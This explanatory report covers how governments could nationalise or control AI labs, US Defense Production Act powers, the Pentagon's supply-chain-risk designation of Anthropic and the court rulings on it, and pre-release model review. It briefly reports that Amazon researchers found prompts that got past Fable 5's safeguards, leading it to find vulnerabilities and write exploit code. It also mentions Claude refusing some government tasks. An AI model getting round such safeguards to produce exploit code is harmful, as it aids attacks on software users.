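# How governments could nationalise AI, and whether state control of one part spreads to others

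## What it means for a state to take control of AI

Nationalisation means that a state takes ownership of a company or industry, or takes over the decisions that its owners would otherwise make. Discussions of nationalising artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. All of these remain in private hands, but governments have many ways to influence them, from buying shares to licensing exports.

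State takeovers tend to come in waves. Mulder (2026), in *The New Wave of Nationalization*, counts four in the past hundred years: banking and industry in the 1930s; industry, utilities and transport after the Second World War; energy and commodities in the 1970s; and a current wave, mainly in commodities, utilities and mining. He puts the assets taken between 2016 and 2026 at $239 billion to $544 billion; the range is wide because the valuations are disputed. His count includes forced sales in which property passed from one private owner to another and the state kept nothing.

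### Ownership and decision rights

A company's owner normally has both a claim on its profits and the authority to run it, but a state can take either without the other. For AI, that authority consists of decision rights, meaning the power to decide what a company builds, who may use it, when it is released and on what terms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats these rights as the real subject of the debate and formal seizure as only the most extreme form of state control.

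A government can exert considerable control over an AI company without buying a share in it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that international access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. Anthropic's owners stayed the same throughout, but for nearly three weeks they could not decide who used the company's main product.

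Conversely, a state could own part of an AI company without running it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies, with its votes capped or suspended and no special power over what their models produce. Citizens would share in the profits, and the companies' managers would stay in charge. The table shows how the two dimensions can combine.

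| | Low state control | High state control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low state ownership** | Voluntary testing: a US order of June 2026 invites labs to give officials 30 days' access to models before release | Golden share: the US government used its special stake in US Steel to keep an Illinois plant open |
| **High state ownership** | Passive public fund: Alaska's Permanent Fund invests resource revenue and pays residents a dividend | State laboratory: Sandia National Laboratories works for the US Department of Energy |

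A golden share is a small or special shareholding that gives a state a veto or a board seat out of proportion to its size. Chinese state bodies hold small stakes of this kind in some technology firms. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the US Steel case as a warning of what officials could do with golden shares in AI companies. A priority order, which belongs in the same cell of the table, lets a government put its order ahead of other customers' orders without owning any of the company. The US government can issue one under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

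The two entries in the lower row need qualification. Alaska owns the whole of its fund but only a small share of any one company in it, so the public there owns wealth more than it owns firms. The 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed would be a closer test, and could fall on either side of the table depending on who voted the shares. State ownership also does not require a state workforce. At Sandia, a subsidiary of the private company Honeywell manages the laboratory under a government contract. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by one of the contractor's employees, describes this arrangement.

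Owning an AI lab does not guarantee that a government can keep it working. The Cairo Review essay argues that a nationalised Chinese lab could fall behind if its best researchers left, even with privileged access to state compute (the computing power used to train and run models). A government can acquire buildings, chips and model files, but it has much less control over the people who know how to make the next model.

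### The layers of the AI supply chain

Frontier labs sit near the end of a long supply chain. Its layers, in order, are minerals, energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and the products built on them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no organisation holds the whole chain, which crosses borders and has no single centre of control. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty over AI as a single condition.

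States have the most control over minerals, because a mine cannot move. A government can own the deposit, license the miner or restrict exports of the ore. Indonesia, the largest nickel producer, banned exports of raw nickel ore from 2020, and mining companies built smelters there to keep their access to the ore, according to ECAEF's *The new mercantilism of resource nationalism*. A company that has already invested in a mine has little choice but to comply or go to arbitration. Buyers further along the supply chain have more options if another country has the same mineral and can refine it.

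Control of energy gives states similar leverage over anyone who needs a lot of power in one place. States can own the generators, as France and Germany did when they took over utilities in the current wave of nationalisations, or they can decide which sites get a grid connection and how soon. An AI company can avoid this control by building its own power plant or choosing another country, but either option takes time and usually needs some government's permission.

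Because few companies can make the most advanced chips, export licences and allocation rules are effective. The United States has tightened controls on advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. A government could also use its control of chips to decide who trains frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led allied project with first, and perhaps exclusive, access to the best chips, which would draw in the largest training runs without a ban on private ones. Companies do look for ways round chip controls. In June 2026, Tribune's *US govt plugs gap in advanced chip exports to Chinese entities* (2026) reported new guidance against one of them, buying chips through Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. Evading chip controls means getting physical goods past an inspector, which is difficult at scale but not impossible.

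Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find. A state can require their operators to report big computing clusters, refuse planning permission, or claim priority for its own work. It can also act through the cloud companies that rent out the machines. The Cairo Review essay suggests that these firms may become quasi-regulators, since Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the concerns that led to the Fable order. A lab can rent capacity in another country, but it has few countries to choose from. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

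How hard it is to avoid state control of a model depends on whether its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A lab that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access can lose its market within hours of an order, as Anthropic did. Published weights can spread around the world within hours, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes, and no order to the developer will bring the copies back. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with the US attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. The models outside state reach are also fairly capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with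 six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

Products are the most scattered layer, because hospitals, banks and software firms build on AI models in thousands of ways. A state can exert control over these products through liability law, sector rules and its own purchasing. For example, the US government can issue a supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. The Defense Department gave Anthropic this label in early 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A firm's ability to avoid state control at this layer depends on having enough private customers to survive the loss of government business.

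States generally have the most control over heavy, fixed assets and the least over files that anyone can copy. But the decisions that worry governments most, such as who may use a model with dangerous cyber abilities, arise at the model and product layers, so governments have a reason to use their control of chips or data centres to influence those layers.

### Where regulation ends and nationalisation begins

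Soft nationalisation is a gradual rise in state control over companies that stay in private hands, and it falls between ordinary regulation and outright takeover. The term came into common use in AI policy in 2024. The Cairo Review essay describes soft nationalisation as already under way in the United States. For China it uses the term "state steering" instead, because officials there direct private companies through plans, licences, purchasing and party channels without owning them.

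International investment tribunals have had to distinguish expropriation from regulation for decades, because a state must compensate foreign investors for expropriating their property but not for normal regulation. Yannaca-Small (2004), in *"Indirect Expropriation" and the "Right to Regulate" in International Investment Law*, surveyed the cases for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In a direct expropriation, the state seizes the property or takes legal title to it. In an indirect or "creeping" expropriation, the owner keeps the title but loses the use or benefit of the property. Non-discriminatory taxes, trade licences, and antitrust or environmental rules generally count as neither. She found no accepted definition that separates indirect expropriation from regulation, and tribunals decide on the facts of each case.

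That law is only a partial guide to AI because it deals with what the owner has lost. A government could take over a lab's release decisions while making its shareholders richer through defence contracts, leaving them with little to claim for. Control is better judged by who makes the decisions. A rule that binds every company and leaves each to work out how to comply is regulation. A licensing system like the one for medicines is also regulation, because officials rule on single products but apply published standards that every maker faces. The state moves towards nationalisation when officials make one company's business decisions at their own discretion, and moves further the more decisions they make and the longer they do so. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis of the Fable order plausible but objected that the order rested on no standards, and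 he called on Congress to supply some.

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, owned by the Chinese technology company Wingtech, is a hard case. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), he told parliament there were serious indications that production capacity, money and intellectual property were being improperly transferred from Nexperia to a Chinese company owned by Nexperia's chief executive.

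There is a good argument that the Dutch intervention in Nexperia was nationalisation in all but name. The minister singled out one company and, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains, could block or reverse any decision that might harm Nexperia's interests, its future as a Dutch and European enterprise, or Europe's supply of its chips. Whether a company's future lies in Europe or China is one of the most basic decisions an owner makes. Wingtech still holds its shares in Nexperia, but Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that Wingtech has too little control over Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China to include them in its accounts.

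However, the Dutch state acquired no shares and did not run the factories. Normal production could continue, the parties could object in court, and the minister suspended the order on 19 November 2025, after seven weeks. Judges were responsible for much of what looks like a takeover. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal imposed its own measures soon after the minister acted, and these lasted. Although Jacobs's *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* described the suspension as a return of control to Wingtech, court-appointed officials were still overseeing Nexperia a year later. In November 2026 they were preparing to sound out investors about a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

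The second argument describes the minister's order better, because the order gave him only a veto for seven weeks, which is much less power than running the company. Together, though, the order and the court's measures deprived Wingtech of most of the benefits of ownership, and it may matter little to the owner which branch of the state was responsible.

### Why writers disagree about the word

Much of the disagreement over whether AI nationalisation has started comes from definitions. Kalash says it has, because in his account it begins with measures that already exist: equity stakes (such as the US stake in the chipmaker Intel), subsidies, dependence on government purchasing, export controls, allocation of compute and national-security vetoes. The R Street Institute likewise counts both outright ownership ("hard") and stakes or profit-sharing ("soft"), though it opposes them all. By contrast,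 Yannaca-Small reserves the term for large-scale takings, by law or executive act, that move property into the public domain. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) also mean a public takeover in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

The word is also politically charged. An opponent of government shareholdings has a reason to call them nationalisation, and so does an executive who wants to alarm his peers. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, as having told other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", with little indication of what form he expected this to take.

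Kalash's broad use of "nationalisation" reflects how gradual the process can be, but it covers very different things. An export control takes a decision away from a company without changing who owns it, while the passive fund he recommends would hold shares and leave decisions to the company. Someone who hears only that nationalisation has begun cannot tell whether the state now shares in the profits, decides who may use the models, or both.

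Two questions about the future matter more than the label. One is which steps governments would take first, and how that would depend on the event that prompts them, such as a cyberattack, a war or the financial collapse of a lab. The other is whether control spreads, for example from chips to models. US export controls have moved in that order, from chips in 2022 to access to running models in 2026. This is consistent with spillover, in which control of one layer causes control of another, but also with a common cause, such as rivalry with China, that would have led Washington to control both layers anyway.

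## How the US government can force an AI company to supply its technology

The US government has two main ways to pressure an AI company that will not sell on its terms. It can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to order the company to supply its technology, or it can designate the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it from government work. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened Anthropic with both at one meeting. It carried out only the second threat, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the law allowed this.

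### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The DPA had seven titles when Congress passed it during the Korean War. Congress renewed only three in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The four that lapsed covered price and wage ceilings, labour disputes, consumer and property credit, and the requisition of property, so the government can no longer use the DPA to seize property outright.

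Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), distinguishes the powers in its main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), which differ greatly in reach. The president can issue priority orders, and agencies do so regularly, including for software and IT services. The president can also require any company he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government used allocation in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian buyers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used allocation since, so courts have had little chance to define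 its limits.

Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money to expand production, which a company can turn down if it dislikes the conditions. The president generally has to issue a formal determination first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In April 2026 President Trump signed several determinations at once, covering the power grid, coal, oil and natural gas, which let him draw on billions of dollars set aside under the Act (E&E News, *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*).

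Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to make developers report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Trump later rescinded the order. Reporting requirements don't control a company's decisions, but officials can use the reports to learn which companies have technology worth ordering. Title VII also lets the government and private firms draw up voluntary agreements, a power Trump invoked for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

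The government can do all of this without declaring war. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have kept widening the meaning of "national defense" until the Act became a general tool of economic intervention.

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed briefly in autumn 2025. They were next due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service (2026), *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*), but by 18 September that date had moved to December (Phillips (2026), *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The new date is probably 11 December, the date to which a stopgap funding package extended an expiring cyber-security law (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

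As of early December, there is no sign that Congress has extended the DPA past September. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in August that a House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it by five years. The previous extension was part of the annual defence authorisation act, but this year's version of that act was still unsettled on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A lapse would remove most of the government's power to compel supply. It would not affect supply-chain risk designations, which rest on other laws.

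### Three demands on an AI company

Title I's reach into an AI company depends on what the government orders. The least controversial demand is a priority order for the same model that everyone else buys, which the government could defend by citing the statute's plain text and decades of routine use.

The company would have few grounds to object. Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, but neither exception applies to a standard product on standard terms. The major questions doctrine would not block the order, because it requires Congress to grant vast powers in clear words, and the statute's words are clear. The First Amendment is also barely relevant, because the order would not change anything the company or its model expresses. The order could still be costly to a lab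 short of computing power, since other paying customers would have to wait.

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use, which was more contentious. The government would argue that this is the same product, because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the terms differ. It has two possible routes to changing those terms. The Commerce Department can override the rule that protects a supplier's regular terms, and the allocation power lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to nobody without them, and that the government is therefore asking for a new product.

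That reply matters because the DPA is unclear about whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so plainly. The Supreme Court had just relied on the major questions doctrine to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three justices, found no exception to the doctrine for national-security laws and treated the lack of precedent as a sign of overreach. By that reasoning, the government's long disuse of the allocation power would count against it.

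On the other hand, Congress wrote the DPA to direct the economy and plainly authorised some compulsion. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win, while Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language favours the government. A court later supported Rozenshtein's view by finding that the limits on the military's version of Claude were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A free-speech objection would also be fairly weak, since the company could leave its model unchanged and keep criticising the uses it disliked.

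An order to retrain the model and remove its safeguards would be much harder to defend. The government could cite the DPA's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. The company would answer that a retrained model is a new product. The major questions objection also gets stronger as a demand moves further from goods already on sale.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills procedural gaps. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the FBI wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had.

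Forced retraining may also violate the First Amendment, but courts have not settled the question. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove the model's refusals would force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

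If a model has learned in training to refuse certain tasks, deleting a clause from the contract will not make it perform them. The government would then have to go from the second demand to the third, retraining, where its legal case is weakest.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited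 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would now have breached a general policy.

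Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

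At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, Pentagon contractors that also provide Anthropic's cloud computing. Civilian agencies started cutting off access to Claude the same day.

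Hegseth then signed a formal determination on 3 March, based on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during military operations, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department notified Anthropic in separate letters that it was acting under two statutes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

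### Why two courts reached opposite results

The second statute in the table is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic filed separate court challenges on 9 March because each statute has its own route to judicial review. The only publicly reported earlier use of either statute's powers was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cyber-security firm with reported Russian ties.

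| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| **Court** | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
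| **Result** | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and permanently blocked the designation on 27 August. She held that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract is not an "adversary" engaged in sabotage. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The evidence did not support Michael's memo either. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. By the end, the government had largely dropped its claim of a hidden back door and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

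Beyond the statute, Lin ruled that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process by acting before hearing its side. But MeriTalk noted that she left the Pentagon free to pick another AI supplier by lawful means. She rejected a separate claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

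The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) dealt with the FASCSA designation, which covers only Defense Department procurement. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "any person" can include an American company with no hostile motive. He also read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the test is what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's motive.

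On that reading, the government did not need to show that Anthropic planned sabotage. The majority said Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure how the model would behave. It concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

The evidence for that fear looks weak. The refusals described in the California ruling happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the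 model and could in theory supply updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, so the ruling gives the department a possible case against any lab whose safeguards it dislikes.

The wording of the statutes explains why the judges disagreed about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution, since both courts considered largely the same events. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that officials excluded the company for refusing a contract term they considered essential. They probably differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin's case covered the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to private contractors, neither of which looks like ordinary purchasing. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower decision about what the department itself would buy.

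The appeals judges also gave more weight to the war with Iran. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. At the May hearing, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her dissent argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product is different. She wrote that under the majority's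 reading, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted by MeriTalk.

She better explains what worried Congress in 2018, which was companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky. The majority's argument from the text is reasonable, because Congress wrote "any person" in one statute and "an adversary" in the other. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about section 3252, the law they thought Hegseth was using, but the Pentagon had also used FASCSA.

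The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling still blocks the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). There is no report of a decision as of early December. In the California case, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* found no further action after the permanent injunction.

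### What exclusion achieves that an order does not

A DPA order would give the government the model it wants, while a designation formally gives the model up. Judge Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other because one treats the company as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger. They can be reconciled if the military wants Claude without limits but considers it unreliable with those limits, which is close to what the D.C. Circuit majority accepted. The government's conduct is harder to explain. Hegseth planned to keep using the product for up to six months despite its alleged danger, and the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's ban. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

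Exclusion is attractive mainly because officials can do it without the company's help. A DPA order would depend on Anthropic's own staff to serve or retrain the model, and they could do the work slowly or badly. Exclusion also avoids the unsettled parts of Title I, because the government is acting as a customer, and courts give it a good deal of freedom to choose what it buys.

Exclusion also harms a company well beyond the lost government contracts. Anthropic's customers started to pull back before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related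 clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Those are the company's own figures, and Lin's injunction stopped the broadest restrictions after a month.

So far, though, Anthropic has kept both limits and lost a customer, so exclusion has not given the state control over what Claude may do. Endrias and Rozenshtein described Hegseth's approach as close to the start of a "partial nationalization" of the industry, which overstates what has happened to Anthropic. The description would be fairer if other labs began to let the Pentagon write their usage policies for fear of the same treatment.

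It is hard to tell whether that is happening. By the February ultimatum, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after Anthropic's designation. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the published wording may allow anything lawful. These companies may have feared exclusion, or they may simply have wanted the business. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. This is better evidence of a chilling effect, though the associations were supporting Anthropic.

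A threat can work without a court victory because the company has to decide whether to comply before it knows how a court will rule. The DPA carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected a lab that received a formal order to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. A designation starts costing money at once, and the FASCSA designation stayed in force for more than six months before the D.C. Circuit ruled on it. The government can also try several statutes, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

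Legal uncertainty adds to this pressure. Trump said in September that the DPA and existing national-security laws already let him rein in dangerous AI, while experts warned that nobody had tested such powers on frontier models. Neither side can easily predict the outcome of a DPA order, but a company that guesses wrong faces prosecution, while the government only loses a case. Anthropic could refuse because it had a large commercial business and considered the two limits essential to its purpose. A lab that relied more on government contracts, or cared less about the disputed clause, would have more reason to give in.

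## How US officials came to review AI models before release

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the government could use Claude, other officials gained a say in whether anyone could use a new model. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. Pre-release review, meaning government testing or approval of a model before the public can use it, developed first from reporting duties and voluntary testing, then from an executive order and two interventions in June 2026.

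### Reporting duties and voluntary testing

In 2023 seven large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would put safety first and share information about risks. Later that year Biden imposed reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, but these duties gave officials no power to hold a model back, and President Trump has since scrapped them.

Voluntary testing continued after those duties ended. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department body, access to new models before and after release (SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). The institute would test the models and suggest improvements, which the companies could ignore. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the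 testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can measure what the underlying model can do. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that evaluators from across government may take part and that some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

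### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The White House drafted an order on such models but abruptly postponed it in late May. Officials disagreed about how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

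Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns cyber defence. In Section 2, Trump told agencies to harden their systems, set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws, and help bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. In Section 4, he told prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI. Section 3 contains the review scheme, which the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defence agency had 60 days to design.

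Under Section 3(a), officials test a model's cyber abilities against classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". Coverage therefore depends on these abilities, not on training compute or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not know in advance where the threshold is.

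Under Section 3(b), a developer can do three things:

- ask officials whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, so the public may wait longer than a month, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order also doesn't name a tester. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, although CAISI did the testing in both of the cases that followed.

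Section 3(c) bars officials from using Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it does not stop them from restricting a model under another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore block a model ten days later without breaching the order.

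The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. According to The Next Web, the White House would not publish the framework, even though it is not classified. On 4 August several companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) described as the current draft in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Because only the participants have read the rules, outsiders cannot check whether a lab has followed them.

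### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a small group of Glasswing partners with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had given the government a preview, and officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the company had already done much of what the order invites developers to do.

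The trouble started when Amazon researchers reported prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that also sells Anthropic's models, reportedly alerted senior officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon's research clearly mattered, but it is less certain who at Amazon contacted which officials.

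Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The NSA's red teams, which had access to Mythos through Glasswing, reportedly lost it because of the order (Defense One, 2026).

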